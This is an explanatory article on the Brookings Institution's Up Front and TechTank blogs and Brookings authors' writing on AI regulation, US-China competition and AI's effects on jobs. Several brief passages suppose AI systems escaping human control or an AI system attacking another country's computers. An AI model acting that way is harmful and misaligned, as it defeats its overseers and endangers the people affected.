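# Up Front, the Brookings Institution's commentary blog, and its writing on AI policy

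## What is Up Front, and how does it relate to Brookings' other writing on AI?

Up Front is the general blog of the Brookings Institution, a nonprofit public policy think tank in Washington, D.C. Researchers from any part of Brookings can use it to comment briefly on current events, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one of its many subjects. Much of what Brookings researchers write about AI appears instead in long reports and books, in short pieces labeled only "Commentary" on the website, or on TechTank, a separate blog about science and technology policy.

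Brookings traces its origin to 1916, when a group of educators, businessmen, attorneys and financiers, including the philanthropist Robert S. Brookings, founded its predecessor, the Institute for Government Research. According to Brookings' *A century of ideas*, the institute was the first private organization devoted to improving government with the advice of outside experts, and its first project concerned the Bureau of Internal Revenue, then the federal tax office. Brookings now has five research programs: Governance Studies, Economic Studies, Foreign Policy, Global Economy and Development, and Brookings Metro, which studies cities and regions. AI is relevant to the work of all five, which partly explains why the commentary on it is so scattered.

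### A general blog among specialized ones

Brookings describes Up Front as "the latest analysis by Brookings experts of current events and breaking news". Readers can filter its posts by expert, program, topic and region. In October 2022, for instance, Richard Reeves and Ember Smith wrote there about gender gaps in American education and the boys left behind.

Brookings gives no start date for Up Front on the blog's page. Its website opened in May 1995 but, according to Brookings' *Pixels and progress* (2023), first supported blogs in the version that ran from October 2007 to 2012, so Up Front is probably no older than that. The web directory Internet Scout describes a Brookings blog where different experts commented each weekday on topics such as immigration policy, disaster preparedness and the federal government's use of technology, and where readers could reply. This may be an early version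 of Up Front, but the description would fit another general Brookings blog just as well.

Brookings also ran Brookings Now, which it set up to promote its research and supplement the blogs of its individual programs. Its posts mostly pointed readers to existing work. One, for example, showed a chart on the size of the US Army and linked to a scholar's book on land warfare. The program blogs had narrower subjects. The Brown Center Chalkboard, which covered education, started as a weekly publication in 2013, and *The Chalkboard is adding more frequent and timely content* later announced that it was joining Brookings' "roster of policy blogs".

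TechTank is the one that matters most for AI. Brookings' *Announcing TechTank* defined its subject as new developments in science and technology policy and their effects on health care, education, economic development, innovation and governance. The contributors were to be scholars from Brookings' Center for Technology Innovation (CTI) and academics whom the editors invited from universities around the country. The first posts that Wittes listed in *Welcome TechTank* were about wireless technology, transatlantic digital trade and technology transfer from universities, rather than AI. By contrast, all four items that Brookings' *TechTank* featured between October 5 and 16, 2026, were about AI. They covered how countries evaluate AI models, the global governance of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), the danger of agents acting as insiders, and an AI pact that President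 Trump had called "morally binding".

The division between the two blogs was never strict, and both covered AI in July 2020. TechTank published a glossary of AI terms on July 13. Nine days later, Up Front published Casey (2020), *Looking towards the future*, Marcus Casey's piece on automation, AI and the training that middle-class workers will need.

### How posts lost their blog names

The old web address of Casey's piece, which contained /blog/up-front/2020/07/22/, confirms that it is an Up Front post. Until 2023, every Brookings blog post had the blog's name and the date in its address. Blumble's *Search Engine Optimization Overview*, an automated audit of the home page in October 2022, recorded a set of these addresses. The table includes the TechTank glossary for comparison.

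| Start of the old address | Where the piece ran | Example |
|---|---|---|
| /blog/up-front/ | Up Front | Gender gaps in US education |
| /blog/techtank/ | TechTank | Glossary of AI terms |
| /blog/fixgov/ | FixGov | House oversight of the executive branch |
| /blog/the-avenue/ | The Avenue | How cities and counties expanded their federal rescue plan commitments |
| /blog/order-from-chaos/ | Order from Chaos | China's 20th Party Congress |
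| /blog/planetpolicy/ | Planet Policy | Zero-carbon targets for poor countries |
| /research/ | No blog; a report | Cryptocurrency and financial inclusion |

Even then, a casual reader could miss the name, because the home page labeled the Up Front post on boys "Education" and only the post's web address identified the blog.

On June 26, 2023, Brookings launched the ninth version of its website. Its announcement highlighted a new search function that finds work by topic or expert, but did not mention blogs (Brookings, 2023). Posts from all the blogs now have addresses beginning with /articles/, and most carry the label "Commentary" where a blog's name might once have appeared. For example, the AI glossary used to have a TechTank address, which Brookings scholar Darrell West linked to while answering questions on an online forum. At its present address, Brookings labels it only "Commentary".

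Readers can't reliably tell from the label "Commentary" what a piece originally was. Brookings also applies it to a history of its website, which is hardly policy opinion, and now files the Chalkboard's announcement, plainly a blog post, under "Research". For pieces older than June 2023, a reader can sometimes identify the blog from an old link in a footnote, forum thread or reading list. Newer posts never had a web address that identified the blog, so the best remaining evidence is the blog's own page, which is how one can tell that Tom Wheeler's October 2026 article on the "morally binding" pact belongs to TechTank and not to Up Front.

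It is unclear whether Up Front still publishes new posts. Brookings still had a page for it in June 2025, with a description and filters, but an archived copy from that month shows no posts. This is weak evidence that the blog has closed, because an archived copy of TechTank's page from October 2026 also lacks the list that the filters are meant to sort, and TechTank was clearly active, with featured items only days old. So far, there is evidence of new, dated posts on TechTank but not on Up Front.

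### Who produces the AI pieces

Now that the blog names are mostly gone, readers can learn more about a piece from where its author works within Brookings than from where it ran. The Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative (AIET Initiative) is meant to connect the different parts of Brookings where these authors work. It existed by May 2020, when its deputy director, Chris Meserole, who was also a fellow in Foreign Policy, was a guest on an episode of the institution's podcast, Brookings' *TechStream* (2020). The episode was about TechStream, another Brookings outlet for technology writing.

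The initiative conducts its own research, holds discussions and links seven centers that Brookings describes as deeply engaged in AI research. The Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology and the John L. Thornton China Center, both in Foreign Policy, deal largely with security and China. The Center for Universal Education, the Center for Sustainable Development and the Africa Growth Initiative approach AI through education and development. The other two are CTI and the Center on Regulation and Markets. Brookings also plans an "AI capability hub" within the initiative to give its scholars AI tools for their research, on the theory that people who use the technology will give better advice about it.

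CTI has the longest public record of short technology commentary because TechTank developed around it. West, CTI's founding director, was also running Governance Studies by 2019 (Brookings, 2019).

The Center on Regulation and Markets does more of its work in private. In 2023 its director, Sanjay Patnaik, launched the AI Policy Idea Incubator, a forum where people from technology companies meet current and former policymakers and researchers. Brookings says the forum addresses an information gap, in which companies know what they are building but the officials who must regulate it often do not, so rules arrive late. The Incubator's initial focus is on productivity, competition between AI companies, and the future of work.

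It has held three meetings, all by invitation. The first, online on June 20, 2023, was about regulating frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) and how government could attract and keep staff who could do it. At the second, on May 9, 2024, the agenda widened to competition, labor markets, national security and geopolitics. The third, on April 23, 2025, covered recent advances in AI, federal and state legislation, and economic growth. Brookings has published the themes and described the guests by sector, but not a record of who argued what, so it is hard to trace any particular article to these conversations.

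Brookings Metro is not among the seven centers, but Brookings presents those as part of a wider network, and Metro was early to write about AI. Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019) wrote a report for Metro on automation and AI that runs to more than a hundred pages, including a chapter of strategies for adjustment, from retraining to help for hard-hit places. Up Front posts are much shorter, and Brookings often publishes work of both kinds.

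### From a book to a post

A short article on automation by the economist Harry Holzer shows how the shortening works. The article came out of a joint research project by Brookings and the Korea Development Institute, a South Korean research body. The project's second book on technological change, *Shifting Paradigms* by Qureshi and Woo (2022), was published on January 11, 2022. It includes Holzer's chapter, *Automation, jobs, and wages* (2022), on pages 123 to 150.

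The online version, Brookings' *Understanding the impact of automation on workers, jobs, and wages*, has roughly 900 words. An editor's note introduces it as the second in "a series of blogs" drawn from the book, and Holzer refers readers to his chapter in the opening paragraph. He then covers how earlier machines affected workers, whether AI will be different, and how policy should respond. Holzer states flatly that the new automation will eliminate millions of jobs, including those of drivers, lawyers and accountants, but he gives no estimate, range or method to support this, so readers who want to test the claim need the chapter.

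The first post in the series, Zia Qureshi's *How digital transformation is driving economic change* for Brookings, stays closer to its source and largely adapts the opening of the book he produced with Cheonsik Woo. Their overview chapter, *Digital Metamorphosis and Economic Change*, begins, "Economic paradigms are shifting. Digital technologies are driving transformative change." The post reverses these two sentences, and its first paragraph ends with the same sentence as the matching passage in the chapter, "The future is arriving faster than expected."

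Brookings' list of the project's output includes Holzer's article, work by Flavio Calvino and Chiara Criscuolo on slow productivity growth, and an event on January 20, 2022, nine days after the book's release. The World Economic Forum republished the first post that same month (Qureshi 2022). The same research thus reached the public as a book, a set of posts, an event and an article on another organization's website, so finding a claim in several of them is not independent confirmation of it.

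The editor's note on Holzer's article establishes that it was a blog post, but not which blog it ran on. The article is now labeled only "Commentary," and it has no old address, like Casey's, that would identify the blog. Up Front is a reasonable guess for a book series that crosses several fields, but it is still a guess, as it is for Qureshi's post.

### Whose view is it?

Brookings prints a standing notice beneath its articles that "each Brookings publication represents the sole views of its author(s)." The notice covers Up Front, TechTank and the unlabelled pieces. When Wheeler wrote in October 2026 that Trump's AI pact was not enough, that was Wheeler's own judgment, and a colleague could have defended the pact on the same blog. Holzer often writes in his article about what "we" must do for displaced workers, but he means American society or its lawmakers and isn't speaking for others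 at Brookings.

Posts titled "Around the halls" illustrate this principle. Brookings poses a question about one event and publishes several scholars' own answers, as it did with Richard Bush, Diana Fu, Ryan Hass, Patricia Kim and Cheng Li after China's party congress in October 2022.

The AIET Initiative comes closest to an exception. Brookings describes it in its institutional voice, writing that "we cannot govern what we cannot measure", and lists transparency and accountability in AI governance among the initiative's aims. That amounts to a belief that AI needs some form of governance, but scholars who would disagree about nearly every actual bill could share it.

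"The blog's stance" on AI can therefore mean only a tendency among its authors, or perhaps in what its editors choose to run. Showing either would take a fairly complete set of posts, and outsiders have had no reliable way to assemble one since June 2023. "Up Front argues" is best read as meaning that the person who signed the post argues it. A statement about what several named Brookings authors think is easier to defend, because anyone can look up the articles and count how many support it.

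## How far do the authors want governments to control AI, and does competition with China change the answer?

Several Brookings authors called in 2026 for binding rules for AI companies. They disagree more about who should write those rules and whether future catastrophes or present harms deserve more attention. Competition with China complicates both questions, because a country that restrains its own companies may fall behind one that does not. The articles and podcasts come mostly from TechTank, Governance Studies and Foreign Policy, and none is confirmed to be an Up Front post.

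### Wheeler's case against self-regulation

Tom Wheeler, who writes for Governance Studies, makes the most sustained case for binding rules. Brookings' page *Tom Wheeler* lists him as a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, and a former head of the industry associations for cable and wireless companies.

Wheeler's argument starts with companies' incentives. In *Governing the AI Transition* (2026), which draws lessons from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, he wrote that without rules, companies can act "unilaterally in their own interest". That alone doesn't show that the public loses, since a company whose product does harm may also lose customers.

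In 2024, Wheeler and Blair Levin argued in *With AI, we need both competition and safety* that without uniform safety standards, competition would lead to a "race to the bottom". Some companies would cut corners to raise profits, and everyone else would suffer the consequences of unsafe products. Wheeler and Levin praised voluntary codes such as the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft, IBM and the Vatican signed, but they wanted an enforceable agreement.

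Wheeler also objects to who gets to write the rules. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, he and Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, criticized the Trump administration's national AI framework. They wrote that "power does not regulate itself", and that the question is whether democratic institutions or the people who wield AI's power will write its rules.

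By September 2026, Wheeler was asking in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) how to ensure that AI labs make decisions in the public interest. That standard is more demanding than requiring labs to keep their promises, because a lab could follow its own safety policy fully and still choose a level of risk that the public would reject.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord contained four voluntary steps. Companies would set up "robust internal controls" and work with an independent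 external auditor to check whether they worked. A committee of each company's board would then evaluate the auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, and said he would consult the industry and then name someone to oversee the agreement. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

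Wheeler responded on TechTank with *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), which objects that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The reported terms support him, because the auditor checks whether controls designed by the company work, and reports to the company's own directors. If those controls ignore some danger, the company can pass an honest audit without anyone examining that danger. The White House committee could in principle fill this gap, but only if it had its own standards and some power to act on them.

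*What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, similarly says the accord's success depends on binding enforcement or federal oversight. Even Amodei, who signed it, said that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion", as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

### What Wheeler would put in its place

Wheeler wants technical and behavioral standards for developing and operating AI, and a dedicated regulator to develop and enforce them. He wrote *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others had called for an AI licensing agency. He kept these two ideas from the proposal but thought licensing itself was impractical and anti-competitive. (Large companies can usually bear the cost and delay of getting a license more easily than start-ups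 can.)

The regulator would probably have to be new. In the podcast *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (2024), from Lawfare, a publication that works with Brookings, Wheeler told Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein that current agencies lack the necessary culture, structure and personnel. He wants regulation to be more agile than theirs.

Wheeler wants regulation to be agile because he also sees a danger in legislating. In his February 2026 piece on the Telecommunications Act, he counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures, and warned that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". A regulator that can revise its standards would partly solve this problem, but Congress would have to give a good deal of discretion to officials whose future decisions it can't foresee.

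Wheeler accepts that companies should have a role in setting AI standards. At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI executives proposed a common framework for setting standards, under which governments would share some oversight responsibilities with companies. In *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he advised the leaders in July to accept, on condition that governments and civil society join the process and that the results be enforceable. He objects to the September accord because it met neither condition, not because companies helped to write it.

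David Beier, an investment executive, and Mark MacCarthy want Congress to regulate AI. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026), they complain that political and industry leaders have swung between promoting AI, leaving the industry to regulate itself, and proposing strict approval requirements before companies can widely deploy powerful systems. They want rules that are international in scope, keep humans at the center of decisions and give a voice to civil society, creators, users and the people AI affects. Like Wheeler, they reject both self-regulation and the strictest approval requirements. They put more emphasis than he does on public trust, arguing that many Americans don't trust AI and that only swift legislation can change that.

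### Catastrophe or present harm?

How strict the rules should be depends partly on what they are meant to prevent. In September 2026 Brookings published *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026), a roundtable in which scholars from across the institution addressed AI's risks and the regulation needed to prevent them. An existential threat is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The same month, Darrell West discussed AI safety proposals with Wheeler and Bill Galston in the TechTank podcast episode *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026).

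An earlier Brookings article, *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* (2025), takes a middle position. Its author welcomed policymakers' turn away from existential risk at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, because time and money were limited and other risks were more urgent, but also thought it crucial that policymakers understand the existential threat as AI approaches human-level general intelligence. The author advised concentrating on urgent risks only "for the time being", so the article is weaker support for the same priorities in late 2026, when models are far more capable.

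Nicol Turner Lee, the director of CTI, has put more weight on harms to consumers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation* (2025), she urged a House committee not to discourage state consumer protections. She warned that people would use AI maliciously to exploit ordinary Americans unless the law maintained human oversight, disclosure and independent audits of automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports that at a Brookings event that December, she predicted an "AI chasm" between people with and without access unless policymakers updated the rules.

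These priorities overlap in practice. An independent auditor could examine a model for both discrimination and dangerous abilities, and both kinds of work need access to the company's systems. But the priorities differ in timing, because a court or agency can correct an automated system's wrongful loan denial after the person complains, while nobody could correct a catastrophe afterwards. An international scientific panel on AI raised this problem in its first annual report, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes. The panel pointed out that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

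### Could existing law or a private regulator do the job?

Other proposals are less intrusive than Wheeler's plan for a new agency. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, proposed adapting existing laws to cover widely used AI applications. For frontier models, he proposed an industry-backed organization under federal oversight that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits.

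Some Brookings work also draws on existing law. *Setting the standard of liability for self-driving cars* (2025) would judge a crash partly by whether a reasonable human driver could have avoided it, and would apply product liability law, which covers faults in design and manufacture. Courts already know how to handle these questions, and a company that expects to pay for crashes has a reason to prevent them. The paper also supports stronger regulation in addition to existing law.

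Wheeler's closest answer comes from antitrust. In *Too little, too late* (2026), he and Baer argued that enforcement after the fact is too slow to keep up with technology markets. Their argument applies only partly to liability. It is strong where harm is irreversible or too large for any company to pay for, and much weaker for car crashes, which courts and insurers have long experience handling. Most of the argument would not count against a division like Walker's, with existing law for ordinary applications and something new for frontier models.

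Elham Tabassi, the director of the AIET Initiative, considered what that new body might be in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). She wrote it with Vinh Nguyen and Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, which published it. The model under discussion was FINRA, the private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency. The three argued that whether an AI version could work would depend on design choices people were already making. For Wheeler, the most important choices would be whether outsiders help set the standards and whether members can ignore them. A FINRA for AI could meet both of his conditions, but Walker's voluntary audits probably wouldn't.

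Wheeler has more trouble answering the objection that a public regulator would serve the president. Stavros Gadinis argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (*Fortune*, 2026) that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, not a regulator that the White House controls. Appealing to democratic institutions doesn't answer this objection, because the presidency is one of them. A president who is satisfied with a "morally binding" accord could appoint a regulator who enforces very little. Fixed terms, like those at the FCC, give some protection, but the president still nominates the commissioners.

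An article in City Journal presents self-regulation, the approach Wheeler rejects, as the best prospect for sensible measures, and compares anxiety about AI with the American alarm over railroads in the 1880s. Wheeler draws a different lesson from the railroads. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he warned that a railroad-style crash could let dominant AI companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. If he is right, waiting does harm even if no accident happens, because a later government will have to regulate fewer, larger companies.

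### Would slowing down mean losing to China?

All these proposals concern what the United States and its allies can do. The physicist Steven Koonin objects that no single jurisdiction can limit which AI capabilities exist, because the knowledge is public and computing power is for sale. He says a country can enforce rules at home on how AI is used, but he thinks some approaches to regulating its development would be counterproductive. Wheeler's G7 standards would cover more countries, but China is not in the G7.

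Tabassi and Kyle Chan, a fellow at the John L. Thornton China Center in Foreign Policy, discussed this problem with the host Thomas Wright on the podcast The Brookings Current. In the episode, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), they talked about the reality of runaway AI, government regulation, the stakes of the US-China technology race, and whether existential fears were overshadowing more immediate threats.

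Alvin Wang Graylin, a guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, called the usual argument against slowing down "complete BS". According to that argument, if the United States slows down, China won't, so China will win and the world will get authoritarian AI. The argument assumes that there is one race, that the American lead is too small to survive a slowdown, and that China would refuse to slow down as well.

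Chan doubts that the United States and China are in a single AI race. On the New York Times podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), he said the word "race" is hard to apply because the two countries have very different goals for AI. He also discussed their differing strategies with Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman on the China Center's own podcast, in *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* (2026). If Chan is right, a pause in training frontier models might not set the United States back much in a contest over putting AI to everyday use. But the countries would still be rivals, because a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks would be useful to a military whatever its developers intended.

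The size of the American lead depends partly on computing power. Chan talked to The New York Times about the limitations of China's AI chips and the country's advantages in energy and in deploying AI.

The chip limitations count against the claim that any slowdown would hand China the lead, but they don't show how long a slowdown would be safe. Computing power alone doesn't determine how capable a model is. Developers can also narrow a gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But if American companies slowed down, their Chinese competitors would have less to copy.

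### Export controls and the official dialogue

China's chip limitations also connect the slowdown debate to export controls. People who think the United States can slow down and still stay ahead because China is short of chips have a reason to keep restricting chip sales, since the restrictions help preserve the US lead. People who think the contest is about adoption have less reason to care about the most advanced chips, and may worry that the controls encourage China to build its own suppliers.

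If the two countries want different things, as Chan thinks, a single decisive victory is less likely. That weakens one argument for strict controls, but a government could still want to keep advanced chips from a rival's military. Chan presented his comparison of the two strategies to a congressional committee in April 2026, in testimony titled *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). The hearing was called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", which presupposes a contest that Chan finds hard to call a race.

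Whether China would slow down too is a question for diplomacy. In September 2026, as American and Chinese officials prepared to meet for a dialogue on AI, the Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, urged them to discuss the risk of humans losing control of the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this might seem foolish, given how little the two governments trust each other. But neither country would benefit from losing control of its own systems, so they share an interest that they lack in most of their competition.

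By November the US and China had a formal AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about emergencies. Brookings scheduled an online discussion of both for November 23, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). An emergency channel requires less of the two governments than an agreement to slow down would. If an AI system in one country began attacking computers in the other, officials could explain that it was an accident before anyone treated it as an act of war. They wouldn't have to reveal how their best models work or accept any limit on building new ones. A joint slowdown would require both, plus a way for each side to check that the other was complying.

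## What do the authors say AI will do to jobs?

Brookings authors who write about work mostly expect AI to change many jobs and eliminate some of them. They disagree about which workers will lose out and whether government should help those workers adjust or try to change what companies use AI for. Much of this writing comes from Brookings Metro. None of the pieces below is a confirmed Up Front post.

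### How machines create and destroy jobs

Harry Holzer writes in his Brookings article on automation that, over time, it often creates as many jobs as it destroys. He explains that machines let each worker produce more, so each unit costs less to make and its price falls. Consumers then feel richer and spend more, and businesses hire people to supply them.

Democracy Journal's *The AI Jobs Paradox* uses the example of the car industry. The industry had very few workers in the 1910s and hundreds of thousands by 1929. In recent decades, more than a million Americans have made cars and parts, despite automation and globalization, and another 1.3 million work at dealerships. This is a favorable example, since cars were a new product that millions of people wanted. Cheaper processing of insurance claims probably wouldn't lead people to buy much more insurance.

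The new jobs also don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. Robots displaced unskilled workers on assembly lines and created work for machinists, advanced welders and technicians, but an assembly worker needs training to become a technician. Workers who now compete with machines may keep their jobs at lower pay, while business owners need less labor and make higher profits. Holzer thinks digital automation has added to inequality in this way since the 1980s, as production and clerical workers lost jobs or pay and many of the new jobs were in either well-paid analytical work or badly paid personal services.

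Holzer expects AI to affect graduates and professionals much more than earlier machines did, because it widens the range of tasks machines can perform. He says little about why AI can do professional work, but Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) explain this in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, a paper for Brookings' Hamilton Project. Traditional computers follow rules specified in advance, so they are good at routine tasks. There is no single best way to write a legal brief or care for a cancer patient, and the people who do this work rely on judgment. AI learns from examples and can improvise, so it can help with these decisions and sometimes make them.

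Holzer is unsure whether workers can learn new tasks fast enough. He wants schools to put more emphasis on communication, creativity and complex analysis. He also wants better retraining for people who lose their jobs or their earning power, with child care and "lifelong learning" accounts to help them finish it. He suggests that the government could subsidize employers who retrain workers and tax those who permanently lay them off because of automation. He would also use taxes and subsidies to encourage "good jobs", which pay well and offer some security and a chance of advancement. For people who have to accept lower pay, he suggests larger earned income tax credits and wage insurance, which replaces part of a displaced worker's lost wages.

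Holzer warns against mandates that make workers so expensive that employers automate sooner, such as a $15 minimum wage in low-wage parts of the country. The same warning applies to his own tax on layoffs, because a company choosing between a new employee and software would have to consider what it might cost to dismiss the employee later.

### What exposure measures

Unlike Holzer, other Brookings authors estimate how many jobs are at risk, usually by measuring exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a technology could perform or change. In *Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019) used data from the McKinsey Global Institute and other sources to estimate what share of the tasks in each of some 800 occupations existing technology could take over. In about 36 million jobs, a quarter of US employment in 2016, the share was above 70%. Another 52 million jobs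 had medium exposure and 57 million had low exposure.

The 36 million exposed jobs will not necessarily be lost. If software takes over 70% of the work of ten clerks at a company that runs payrolls for other businesses, three clerks can do what remains, provided the company has the same amount of work as before and can rearrange it. The other seven lose their jobs. But if lower prices bring in a little over three times as much business, the company still needs all ten, even though the exposure is 70% in both cases. Jobs with lower exposure can also be lost, since an employer could close a whole department whose tasks were only half automatable and send the rest of the work elsewhere.

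History also counts against a literal reading. *Automation won't bring an apocalypse*, Brookings' summary of the same research, reports that the American economy added a net 54 million jobs between 1980 and 2016, while computers and robots displaced millions of workers from routine middle-skill jobs. Population growth must explain part of that gain, but the ratio of jobs to workers also rose. Many of the displaced workers moved into low-wage services, so the total is weak evidence of how they fared.

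The January 2019 report found that less educated workers were the most exposed. Jobs requiring a bachelor's degree had an average exposure of 24%, compared with 55% for jobs that required less education. Men were more exposed than women because more of them worked in production, transportation and construction. Muro and colleagues warned that these patterns could change as AI began to put pressure on better-paid, nonroutine work.

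A second Metro report, in November 2019, used a different method and found better-paid workers the most exposed to AI. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, list it among several studies that reached this result for white-collar occupations requiring education beyond high school. Such studies often compare descriptions of workers' tasks with what AI can do. The two reports don't really contradict each other. The first covered automation in general, including the machines that threaten packaging and food preparation jobs, and a packaging machine operator can be highly exposed to automation but hardly exposed to chatbots.

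Newer estimates focus on language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Manning and colleagues score each occupation with a formula from Eloundou and others, E1 + 0.5 × E2. E1 is the share of the occupation's tasks that a language model could greatly speed up on its own, and E2 is the share for which it would need additional software. An occupation with 40% of its tasks in the first group and 30% in the second would score 0.55. The weight of one half is a judgment about how much of that software will be built, and the score doesn't depend on whether any employer has adopted the technology.

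### Who could cope with losing a job?

Even an accurate forecast of job losses wouldn't show how much each loss hurts the worker. A lawyer with savings in a large city can usually look for work longer than a receptionist in a small town. Manning and colleagues therefore combined exposure to AI with an index of "adaptive capacity", the ability to get through a job loss and find new work. The index has four parts: workers' easily accessible savings, the transferability of their skills to growing occupations, the density of the places where they work, and their age. It covers 356 occupations that make up about 96% of the American workforce.

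Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. They include software developers, financial managers and lawyers. Another 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Most of these workers do clerical and administrative work, including many of the country's 2.5 million office clerks, and about 86% are women. Their share of local employment is highest in college towns and small state capitals.

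The size of the vulnerable group is less certain than these figures suggest. Manning and Aguirre (2026) also give 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workers in their sample, in their working paper *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* In a book chapter with the same title, they give 3.3 million, or 2.5%. In both versions, they identify clerical and administrative workers as the main group at risk, so that finding is safer to use than either total.

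A bigger weakness is that the evidence behind the index comes mostly from local job losses, such as layoffs at one employer while similar employers kept hiring. A software developer's skills transfer well if only one company is cutting staff, but much less well if AI reduces demand for developers, analysts and technical writers at the same time. Manning and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which makes their reassuring result for professionals least reliable for the kind of broad decline in demand that worries people most.

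According to other Brookings research, described in Route Fifty's *Report warns of AI’s impact on non-college grads’ careers* (2026), 15.6 million of the 70 million American workers who acquired their skills without a college degree are in jobs highly exposed to AI. Many of these are clerical and customer service jobs, which have traditionally let people build skills and move up. If such jobs disappear, some workers lose a route to better pay they had yet to take, and an index based on their present occupation won't measure that loss.

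### Has AI started to eliminate jobs?

Researchers at Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, looked for signs that AI had actually replaced workers in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, they would expect the share of people in the most exposed jobs to fall. That share hardly changed, and they did not find that unemployed people came increasingly from exposed occupations.

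The researchers also compared the period with the early years of computers and the internet. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did then, but they noted in the Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) that the acceleration began before AI was widespread at work. Employers were slow to adopt AI, partly because they worried about privacy and liability. The researchers saw a greater danger in companies redesigning whole workflows. About half of the use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude helped people with their tasks, but 77% of the tasks that businesses ran through its programming interface were for automation.

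The study was designed to detect an economy-wide upheaval, and its authors said it could miss smaller, localized disruptions. Such disruptions are most likely among young workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2025 study in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen matched AI exposure scores to detailed payroll records from the company ADP. Employment fell more for young workers in the more exposed occupations. In an August 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) put the fall at about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two-fifths of jobs.

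The timing of the declines for young workers makes them harder to interpret. One of the researchers behind the October 2025 study points out in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* that they began immediately after ChatGPT appeared. Few employers can have reorganized their work around a chatbot that quickly. Another possible cause is remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate, according to McKinsey, that remote work explains much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates.

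By November 2026 the slowdown was visible beyond the youngest workers. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. They attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2%, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

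This weakens the more reassuring finding of 2025 but doesn't refute it. White-collar jobs and highly exposed jobs overlap but are not identical, and the newer report covers more than a year of additional data. The earlier search for unemployed people affected by AI was also poorly suited to detecting a hiring slowdown, because a graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation to score for exposure.

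The new report can't establish that AI caused the gap. Its authors say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020. Their best evidence for AI's role is that in industries where AI is widely used, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while across the broader economy it barely changed. But the share could have fallen similarly without AI if those industries hired unusually many beginners in 2021 and 2022. Comparing otherwise similar employers that did and didn't adopt AI would help separate the two explanations.

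### Helping workers or changing the technology

If employers are cutting hiring more than they are laying people off, some familiar remedies will miss many of those affected. Darrell West's proposals in Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* (2025) respond to layoffs that companies had already made. He would expand benefits, loosen job licensing requirements, increase retraining and ensure access to high-speed internet. West also thinks employers have some responsibility to pay for retraining, and that governments should consider larger tax credits for businesses that retrain workers they have laid off.

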